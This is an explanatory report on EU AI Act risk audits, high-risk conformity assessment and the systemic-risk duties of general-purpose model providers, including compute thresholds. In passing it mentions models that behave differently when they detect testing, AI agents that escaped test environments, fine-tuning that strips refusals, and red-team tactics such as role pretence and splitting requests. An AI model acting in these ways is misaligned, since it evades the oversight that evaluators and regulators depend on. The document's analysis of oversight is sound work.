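# Government evaluation and safety standards for frontier AI models, and the EU AI Act's risk audits before harm

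## What a risk audit before harm is, and who carries it out

A risk audit is a structured check, made before harm occurs, of whether a product's maker has found and controlled its risks. Governments have long required such checks for medicines, aircraft and lifts. In recent years they have begun to apply the idea to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The European Union included risk audits in its AI Act of 2024, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere.

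Suppose a company plans to release a new model next month. Its staff have found that the model can locate flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. That skill could help network administrators repair their systems, but it could also help criminals break in. Nobody has been harmed yet. If no law covers the case, the government can ask the company to wait, but the company can refuse.

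In the EU, the company that develops a model and places it on the market (the "provider") has legal duties if the model carries "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is among the most advanced and could do damage across the whole EU market or society. Article 55 of the Act, as it stands in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider to evaluate the model, which includes deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, and report serious incidents. It does not need permission to release the model, but the Commission can step in and ask it to restrict or withdraw the model.

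### Acting before harm and acting after it

The strictest rule that applies before harm occurs is a licence requirement, under which nobody may sell the product until an authority approves it. A testing duty is milder because the company must gather evidence but still decides whether to release the product. Conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold, can take either form. For some products the maker does the assessment alone, while for others an outside body must approve the result.

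Rules that apply after harm leave a company free to sell its product but make it pay if it causes harm. Under liability rules, injured people sue the company for compensation, while a fine for damage goes to the state. The AI Act's fines differ from both because they punish a breach of duty whether or not anyone was hurt. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Withholding documents or access to a model is enough to incur a fine.

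The economist Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that decide whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

- whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk;
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it causes;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit altogether;
- what each method costs to administer.

In the hacking case, liability gives a company less reason to take precautions because the company may be unable to pay for all the damage, or may escape paying at all. Let H be the damage from a wave of break-ins, A the company's assets, and s the chance that the victims sue and win. A precaution that lowers the probability of the break-ins by d is worth d × H to society and d × s × (the smaller of H and A) to a company that worries only about lawsuits. Suppose, for illustration, that H is €50 billion,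 A is €10 billion, s is one half and d is one percentage point. The precaution is then worth €500 million to society and €50 million to the company, so the company will reject it if it costs more than €50 million, even when the benefit to society far exceeds the cost. In this case s may well be low, because the intruder is a third party and a hospital whose files were encrypted may never learn which model helped write the code.

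The company's greater knowledge supports the opposite conclusion, because the company knows how it trained the model and what its testers saw. A regulator that lacks this information may order expensive precautions against a small risk and overlook a serious one. Administrative cost probably matters less, since the strictest duties fall on only a few companies.

The comparison should also include reversibility, which is not on Shavell's list. The case for waiting to see whether harm happens gets weaker as the possible harm gets larger and more permanent. Compensation works when money can put the injured person back where they were, as it can for a shop that loses three days of trade. But payment cannot make leaked medical records secret again, and a company cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

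Regulation is still not sufficient by itself. In Shavell's (1984) formal model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulation alone fails because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability alone fails because some parties escape suit or cannot pay in full. Using both is generally better. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) adds another reason to combine them, which companies might welcome. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of an unpredictable judgment keeps firms from doing useful things. Safety standards set in advance can reduce that fear if firms that meet them face lower damages or, in some situations, none. The AI Act offers a weak version of this protection. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of the commitments the provider made in a code of practice, but this leaves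 open what the provider might owe a victim.

The case for acting early therefore depends on whether the regulator can get hold of what the company knows. Audits are the usual means.

### Five activities that go by the name of audit

In a model evaluation, testers give the model questions or tasks and study what it does. For the hacking case, they might have it attack a practice network and record how far it gets. The company's own staff or outside specialists can do this. The result has no legal effect by itself, but it informs what the developer does next. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, describes the usual responses: the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests from the general public, fixes a fault and tests again, or postpones the release. It is doubtful how much a test proves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research,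 a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to get results that are informative beyond the test setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

An audit of the company's safety process examines the people and procedures around the model. The auditor reads internal rules, minutes and test logs, interviews staff, and asks, for example, whether anyone with the power to stop the release saw the hacking results. Depending on who commissioned it, the audit leads to a report to the board, a public statement, or a finding that a regulator can use. It can find things that an evaluation misses, but it cannot replace one, because a good process does not guarantee a safe model and a careless company may still produce one. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that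 safety claims depend on choices about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels providers to disclose these as choices. She has a point, although Article 53 does require providers to document their testing process and its results, which gives the regulator a starting point.

Certification is a pass-or-fail check of a product against a fixed list of requirements, which must be precise enough to check against. A conformity assessment body that a public authority has approved examines the technical file and sometimes the product. Where the law requires a certificate, the maker cannot sell the product without one. The AI Act uses certification for some high-risk systems, such as AI in certain regulated products, but has no certificate for general-purpose models.

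An authority that inspects does not need the company's consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, lets officials of the Commission's AI Office enter business premises, question staff and seal records, with police help if the company obstructs them. Continued refusal can cost a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover per day. These powers cover certain AI systems, including a chatbot that a provider builds on its own model. For the model itself, the Commission can instead demand documents, information and access to run its own evaluation.

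Incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong. The company, an authority or an independent team reconstructs the event from logs, messages and interviews, which may lead to a repair, a penalty or a change to the next round of tests. In November 2026, for example, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. An investigation is not strictly a risk audit, because it follows the event, but it can show whether earlier audits examined the right risks.

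### Law, standard, code and promise

All of these checks require a standard, and how much a finding matters depends on what kind of rule the company has broken.

The AI Act is a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and a breach can bring a fine or an order. Its wording is broad, however. Article 55 requires evaluation according to "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify which tests to run.

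Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. A European standards body writes them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. A company may ignore the standard without penalty, but must then prove compliance another way.

A code of practice serves a similar purpose until a harmonised standard is available. The AI Office organises the drafting and may invite providers and national authorities to take part; civil society groups and academics may support the work. The July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models was drafted this way. A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that doesn't must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. Departing from the Code is therefore not in itself a breach of the Act, but the provider may then struggle to show the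 Commission how it meets Article 55.

Companies write voluntary commitments themselves, sometimes with a government's involvement. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at the White House that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company that breaks such a pledge risks embarrassment and perhaps new legislation, but the pledge itself carries no fine. Under EU law, however, if a provider offers during talks with the AI Office to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by formal decision.

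Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of very capable models to evaluate them but does not specify an outside tester. The expectation of outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed. In the Portuguese business press, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges these providers to have external experts test their models. That goes further than the Act's text. NPR wrote that the Act only recommends outside testing, which understates the commitment signatories have made.

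### The public bodies

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose models under Article 88. It does this through its AI Office, which gathers information, evaluates models and prepares enforcement. National authorities remain responsible for most other AI systems.

The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and cannot fine anyone, but the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model. In November 2026 the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair with a two-year term (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

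The Commission chooses the members of the Scientific Panel for their expertise, and they must be independent of every AI provider. The Panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The AI Office may then evaluate the model itself.

CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, are private associations of national standards bodies. Experts, many from industry, draft the standards in technical committees. The two organisations have no power to inspect or punish.

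The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's technology department. It tests advanced models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers, but it has no power to forbid a release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the government renamed it in 2025. It relies on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models.

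### When the AI Act's rules apply

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the dates of several stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except the deadline for older models, which comes from *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys.

| Date | What applies |
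|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties; transparency rules begin |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
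| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

The European Parliament and Council said they amended the Act because late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had burdened companies. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and will not automatically move again if the standards are still missing. The delay has also widened a gap that the Act had from the start. The checks on high-risk AI in regulated products, from which the whole approach grew, were due in August 2027, one year after the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and will now begin two years after the Commission gained that power.

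## How the AI Act checks high-risk systems before they are sold

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems follow a method that the European Community adopted in 1985 to let a maker sell one version of a product in every member state. Until then, legislators had tried to agree on technical details product by product, which could take years. Under the 1985 method, the law states only the results a product must achieve, known as essential requirements. A lift, for example, must not fall if its cable breaks. Standards bodies supply the technical detail, such as how strong the brake must be and how to test it. The maker then gathers proof that its product meets the requirements, signs a declaration saying so, and puts the letters CE on it.

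The CE mark on a phone charger is usually the maker's own claim that it meets EU requirements, and no official has examined the charger. For riskier products, such as pacemakers, the maker first needs a certificate from a notified body. This is an outside assessor, often a private company, that a member state has approved and reported to the Commission. National market surveillance authorities inspect some goods already on sale and can order a maker to withdraw them.

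The AI Act applies this method to two groups of systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already had safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Annex III lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. In many of these areas the likely harm is to a person's rights. If a program rejects a woman's application because of her sex, an engineer couldn't measure the harm on a test bench, and the discrimination may show up only across thousands of applications.

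### A CV-screening tool from design to use

Suppose a software company wants to sell a program that scores job applications and shows recruiters the twenty highest. Under the AI Act, the company is the "provider" and an employer that uses the program is a "deployer".

The company must first decide whether its program is high-risk. Annex III covers AI that analyses and filters job applications, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines the test is how much the system actually influences the decision, so a program can be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Terms of use that forbid ranking applicants would not exempt the program if the company's marketing promotes that use.

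Article 6(3) exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into one format. It never exempts a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their suitability for a job is almost certainly profiling. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) warns that the exemption could become a loophole if companies read it broadly, because even simple file handling can affect people's rights when the results are inaccurate. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before sale and register the system. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

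Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues for the product's whole life. The company lists the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both from normal use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter who never looks below the top twenty. It estimates how serious they are, takes measures against them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the program against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The company chooses these itself, unless a standard supplies the thresholds.

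Under Article 10, the training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If the program learned from the past decisions of firms that mostly hired men, the company must look for the resulting bias and correct it. This can require sensitive information such as applicants' ethnicity, because the company can't otherwise tell whether the program rejects ethnic minority applicants more often. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows providers to process such data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

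Articles 11 to 15 deal with evidence and control:

- The company compiles a technical file on how it built and tested the program (Article 11).
- The program automatically records events while it runs (Article 12).
- The instructions tell employers what the program can do and where it is unreliable (Article 13).
- The design lets a person understand, question and override the scores (Article 14).
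- The program reaches a suitable level of accuracy, which the company states in the instructions, and withstands errors and attacks (Article 15).

The company then carries out the conformity assessment, which for a recruitment tool follows the three steps of "internal control" in Annex VI. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical file with the essential requirements, and checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring after sale match the file. If it is satisfied, it signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. It must keep the file for ten years.

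After the sale, the company must collect data on how the program performs and report serious incidents to the national authority. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so illegally screening out older applicants could qualify. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reports that the Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for these incidents, separate from the template for general-purpose models. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A program that keeps learning from recruiters' choices does not need one for changes that the company determined in advance and described in its file.

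Some deployers must also assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers of certain other systems, including those for credit scoring. A city council that uses the program to hire clerks must do this assessment. A supermarket chain doesn't have to, but it must tell applicants that it uses AI. The council must describe how and how often it will use the program, who is affected, what could go wrong, who oversees it, and how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

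In November 2026 the Commission opened a draft template for this assessment for comment until 15 January 2027. Uuk reports that deployers will have to use the final version, and that the duty applies from 2 December 2027. The template should make assessments easier to compare. The Spanish consumer federation CECU criticised the duty in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and the template does not resolve that objection. Article 27 does not require the council to wait for the authority's approval after submitting its assessment.

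### Who does the assessment

No outsider examines the CV tool before it reaches its first customer, which is normal for the systems listed in Annex III. Article 43 prescribes internal control for seven of the annex's eight areas. Only some biometric systems fall under Annex VII, which requires a notified body to examine both the quality management system and the technical file.

| System | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
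|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including recruitment, credit scoring and education | The provider alone |
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider alone or with a notified body, as it chooses |
| Biometrics, where suitable standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body; for police, immigration and asylum uses, a public authority takes its place |
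| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |

A notified body must examine a face-recognition system if no harmonised standard exists. Once a standard exists and the provider has followed it, the provider can do the assessment alone. New standards may therefore reduce outside checking of biometric systems.

Recital 125 of the Act, which the German data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces, explains the choice of self-assessment by saying that professional certifiers have experience with product safety but that AI in other areas brings different risks. It therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later bring notified bodies into the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough competent assessors.

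Internal control is a risk audit in the broad sense, although an auditor is usually someone other than the party being examined. As with a tax return, the company does the assessment itself and keeps the records, which an authority may ask to see later. For the CV tool in Germany, that authority would probably be the Federal Network Agency. This puts some pressure on the company, because it must make written claims that an official can later test against its data and logs.

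Self-assessment also requires companies to know what to look for. In *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report based on interviews with people who work with such systems, FRA found that many developers, sellers and users do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. Such a company could complete every step of Annex VI in good faith and still miss discrimination in its system.

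### The PIP breast implants

Adding more notified bodies might not prevent failures, because the best-known failure of the EU method happened under the supervision of one. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE mark after the German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. PIP had declared that it used medical-grade silicone but filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants.

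According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV visited the implant manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never inspected the business records, which might have shown what silicone PIP was buying, and never had the implants tested. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect records or test devices, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. German and French courts later disagreed on whether TÜV owed the victims compensation.

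Critics blame the weakness on the contract between maker and assessor. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, so a strict assessor may lose customers to a lenient one. Article 43 keeps this arrangement for AI by letting the provider choose any notified body. The PIP case shows that an assessor can approve a manufacturer's paperwork for years without learning what is in the product. It cannot prove on its own that the fee caused the failure, since a determined fraudster might also have deceived an assessor paid by the state. An experiment with pollution auditors in India gives better evidence that the source of payment matters.

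Defenders of the system reply that a public agency would need a large staff to examine every lift, toy and medical device before sale, while assessors who charge fees can grow with demand and gain specialist knowledge from working with many manufacturers. This argument has some merit, especially for AI, where governments compete with companies for scarce engineers. But public inspection was feasible at PIP. The US Food and Drug Administration inspected a PIP plant in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about how it made its saline implants, a different product from the silicone ones.

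The EU responded by keeping notified bodies and giving them stricter duties. Its 2017 medical device regulation requires them to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years. The AI Act gives notified bodies access to training data and, where other checks are not enough, to the trained model. These powers would help against an AI company that documents one version of its system and sells another. They do not apply to the CV tool, because no notified body is involved.

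### Standards written largely by industry

Critics make a similar complaint about the private organisations that write the standards. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that these organisations would do much of the Act's real rule-making. Companies can pay engineers to attend years of committee meetings, while few charities or trade unions can afford to.

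Setting a technical standard can involve a choice between values. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. The CV tool shortlists 200 men and 150 women, all of them qualified. The tool might fail a standard that requires similar shortlisting rates for men and women, because it picks 20% of all the men and 15% of all the women. But it would pass a standard that compares only qualified applicants, because it picks half of those of each sex. Article 10 requires the company to examine its data for bias but does not specify which of these tests to use. If a standards committee chooses one, companies across the EU have a strong reason to adopt it, because the law then presumes that they comply.

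Experts who build such systems know which tests are workable, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* (the name of a draft standard), counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that can also comment to the committee, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies. The European Commission then reviews each finished standard. According to its *General FAQ*, a standard creates the presumption of compliance only if the Commission finds that it reflects the law accurately and lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

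How much these safeguards help depends on whether the committee acts on the comments, which time pressure has made less certain. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, the standards bodies will skip the formal vote on a draft that passes its public enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. Such a draft may therefore be published unchanged even if an equality body has found a serious fault in it.

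### Why the standards were late, and what the Omnibus changed

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted them by April 2025. The committees missed that date. Sources differ on the revised deadline. The European Parliament's research service gives August 2025, while slides that CEN and CENELEC prepared for the Council of the EU give August 2026. The later date is more plausible, since the Commission revised its request only in mid-2025. The same slides projected delivery in the second half of 2026, when the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin.

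Several things probably slowed the work. The committees started before the legal text was final, and they need broad agreement among national delegations. They also could not simply adopt existing international standards, because many of those help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the AI Act covers risks to other people, such as the applicant whom the program rejects.

The standards bodies announced the first standard, EN 18286, on 30 July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It covers a provider's quality management system. The Parliament's research service dates its publication as a harmonised standard to October and says the others are still under development. The maker of the CV tool therefore has a standard for organising its work but none yet for measuring bias or accuracy.

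The Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that Parliament and Council replaced this mechanism with fixed delays, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fixed dates let companies plan, and they prevent slow committees from postponing the duties indefinitely. However, companies may again have to meet the duties before the standards meant to explain them are ready.

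The delay also means that more systems may never be assessed. If the company sells its first copy of the CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool without a conformity assessment as long as it does not significantly change the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Most software changes often, so many providers will eventually lose the exemption, but a company that wants to keep it has a reason not to improve its product.

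The Omnibus also changed the rules for AI in regulated products. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission may also lift particular AI Act duties where another product law protects people equally well. Notified bodies approved under older product laws may assess AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin, so bodies that want to continue will need approval under the AI Act.

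### Systems without an intended purpose

Every step in the CV tool's assessment depended on its "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical file. The provider could list the risks because it knew the tool would rank applicants. It could judge whether the data were representative because it knew roughly who would apply, and it could measure accuracy because it had decided what a good shortlist looks like.

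A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. The same model may rank applicants and write software, and its developer cannot list every use in advance. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on these models, but Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations.

The high-risk rules can still cover some uses of such a model. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a CV-ranking tool, Article 25 can make the employer the provider, with all the duties described above. Legal 500 reports that the Omnibus now specifies the information, technical access and help that the original provider must give the employer, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for refusal. Even so, the employer would have to vouch for a model trained on data it has never seen. Its assessment would cover only the model's use in recruitment, and not, for example, whether the model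 could help someone break into a hospital's network.

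## How the same logic was extended to general-purpose models

Unlike the 2021 proposal, the AI Act gives companies that train general-purpose models their own duties. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links this change to the rapid spread of generative AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A week later the Council adopted a position that mentioned general-purpose AI but left most of the detail to a later Commission act. In June 2023 Parliament went further and sought to make every developer of a "foundation model" (a near-synonym for a general-purpose model) reduce foreseeable risks, register the model and involve independent experts in evaluating it.

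In November 2023, shortly before the final talks, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, at first without penalties. They argued that the risk lies in what people do with a model and that the law should regulate those applications. France and Germany also had young developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that they hoped would compete with American companies. Regulating applications works fairly well for recruitment, where an employer or software firm stands between the model and the applicant and can test the finished tool, but it works badly for hacking, because a criminal can use the model directly, with no other company in between to regulate.

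The negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The agreement gave providers of all general-purpose models duties on documentation and copyright, and gave providers of the most advanced models further duties to control systemic risk. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but a provider can still use a code of practice to show that it meets its binding duties.

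### What counts as a systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), which the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page. Each clause of the definition narrows or widens the category.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If last year's models could already find the same software flaws as the new one, the new model's hacking skill may not meet this condition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the threshold changes over time. A model can therefore fall below it because its competitors have improved, without becoming any safer. The Commission's Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), mentions one possible justification, that society may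 adapt to more advanced models. Hospitals can repair the software flaws that a model exposes, for example, but it is harder to see how they would adapt to a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", for either of two reasons. One is the model's reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. A small bias in medical answers matters more when fifty million people read them. According to the study, some risks of this kind depend on wide use, whether or not the model is at the frontier. This is hard to reconcile with the opening clause, which ties every systemic risk to frontier-level capabilities.

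The other reason is "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because the effects need only be reasonably foreseeable, the Commission can act before anyone is hurt. The Act sets no minimum probability. It defines risk in general as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a small chance of a very large harm can qualify.

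Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model. A faulty model may be built into thousands of products whose makers did not create the fault and may be unable to repair it, whereas a faulty brake endangers the passengers of one type of lift.

### From training run to designation

A company first has to establish whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines give a rough test. A model qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer format for decimals. The test has exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training used ten times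 as many operations.

The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two routes into the systemic-risk category. A model enters automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also place a model in the category by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

Developers usually estimate training compute, the total number of operations, with a simple formula:

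C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the company trains it. The 6 arises because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

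6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is above the line. The company can check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. With 10,000 chips that can each do about 10^15 operations per second and run at half that speed, the training would take about four weeks. At an assumed rental price of €2 per chip per hour, it would cost about €13 million.

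The formula leaves out some computation that counts toward the threshold, such as the computation used to generate training data. Suppose the model has only 150 billion parameters, so that training takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. The company had a model of the same size write 5 trillion tokens of training text and kept only the best fifth. Under the guidelines, it must count the computation used to write all 5 trillion tokens, unless the text is publicly accessible. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, which adds 1.5 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, so this smaller model is also above the threshold.

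Providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. A company that honestly estimates 0.95 × 10^25 floating-point operations, just below the threshold, need not notify anyone yet, although the true figure could be above 1.2 × 10^25. It must keep tracking the compute it actually uses.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so a provider can know early that it will meet the condition. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate its compute before the main training run begins, so the Commission may learn of a model months before it exists. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to reach it.

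The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The company with the 1.2 × 10^25 model might show that leading models used twenty times as much compute and score far better on the same tests. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the danger, because under the guidelines, safeguards are a way of meeting the duties, not grounds for exemption. This is sensible, since otherwise nobody outside the company would have to check whether the safeguards work.

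The second route is for models below the threshold. Annex XIII lists what the Commission considers: parameters, data, compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Commission presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. It can start this procedure itself or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. A provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of all models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection.

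### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many firms take an existing model and train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a firm becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

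For the 200-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 4 × 10^24 operations. A company that trains the model further on 10 billion tokens of legal documents uses 1.2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the original compute and far below the threshold. If the model carries systemic risk and the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations instead. A firm that exceeds the threshold takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, but it has to document only the modification.

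The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet this threshold and calls it mainly forward-looking. It says it set the threshold this high because, beyond that point, the original provider can no longer reasonably foresee how the risk will change. This implies that the original provider must foresee the effects of smaller changes. That is a heavy responsibility for a company that publishes its weights, since a little further training can be enough to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. Compute is a poor measure of how much such a change matters. Someone who removes a model's refusals this way has arguably changed its systemic risk significantly, which is the guidelines' underlying criterion, but would fall well below the one-third threshold.

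The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) date from 18 July 2025 and do not bind providers or courts. The Commission promised to review them in light of experience, but their official download page still had the original version in May 2026. The Omnibus left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, including the 10^25 threshold.

### The four duties of Article 55

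Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk also have the four duties in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. With the hacking model, they might pretend to be a network administrator to get it to write an attack, or split a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps. The provider must document these attempts. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that evaluation should take place "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", though a recital explains a law and does not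 create duties by itself. The page also says that the testers may be internal or independent, so the independent experts that Parliament demanded in 2023 became optional.

The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use. This is broader than testing. An evaluation might show that the model can break into a practice network, while the assessment also covers who would want to do that to a real hospital, how many people could, and what would stop them. The word "development" suggests that risks can count before a model is on sale, though how far the law covers testing before release became disputed in 2026. Under the guidelines, this work must continue throughout the model's life, which begins with the start of the main training run.

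The third duty is to track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The model may cause the harm indirectly, so a criminal's attack using the model could qualify. An attack that the company stopped in time probably would not, even if it revealed a dangerous weakness.

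Lastly, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. This supports the other duties, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the provider tested.

Article 55 leaves open how quickly "without undue delay" is and how much security is adequate. The Code of Practice spells out these duties.

### The two regimes compared

| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
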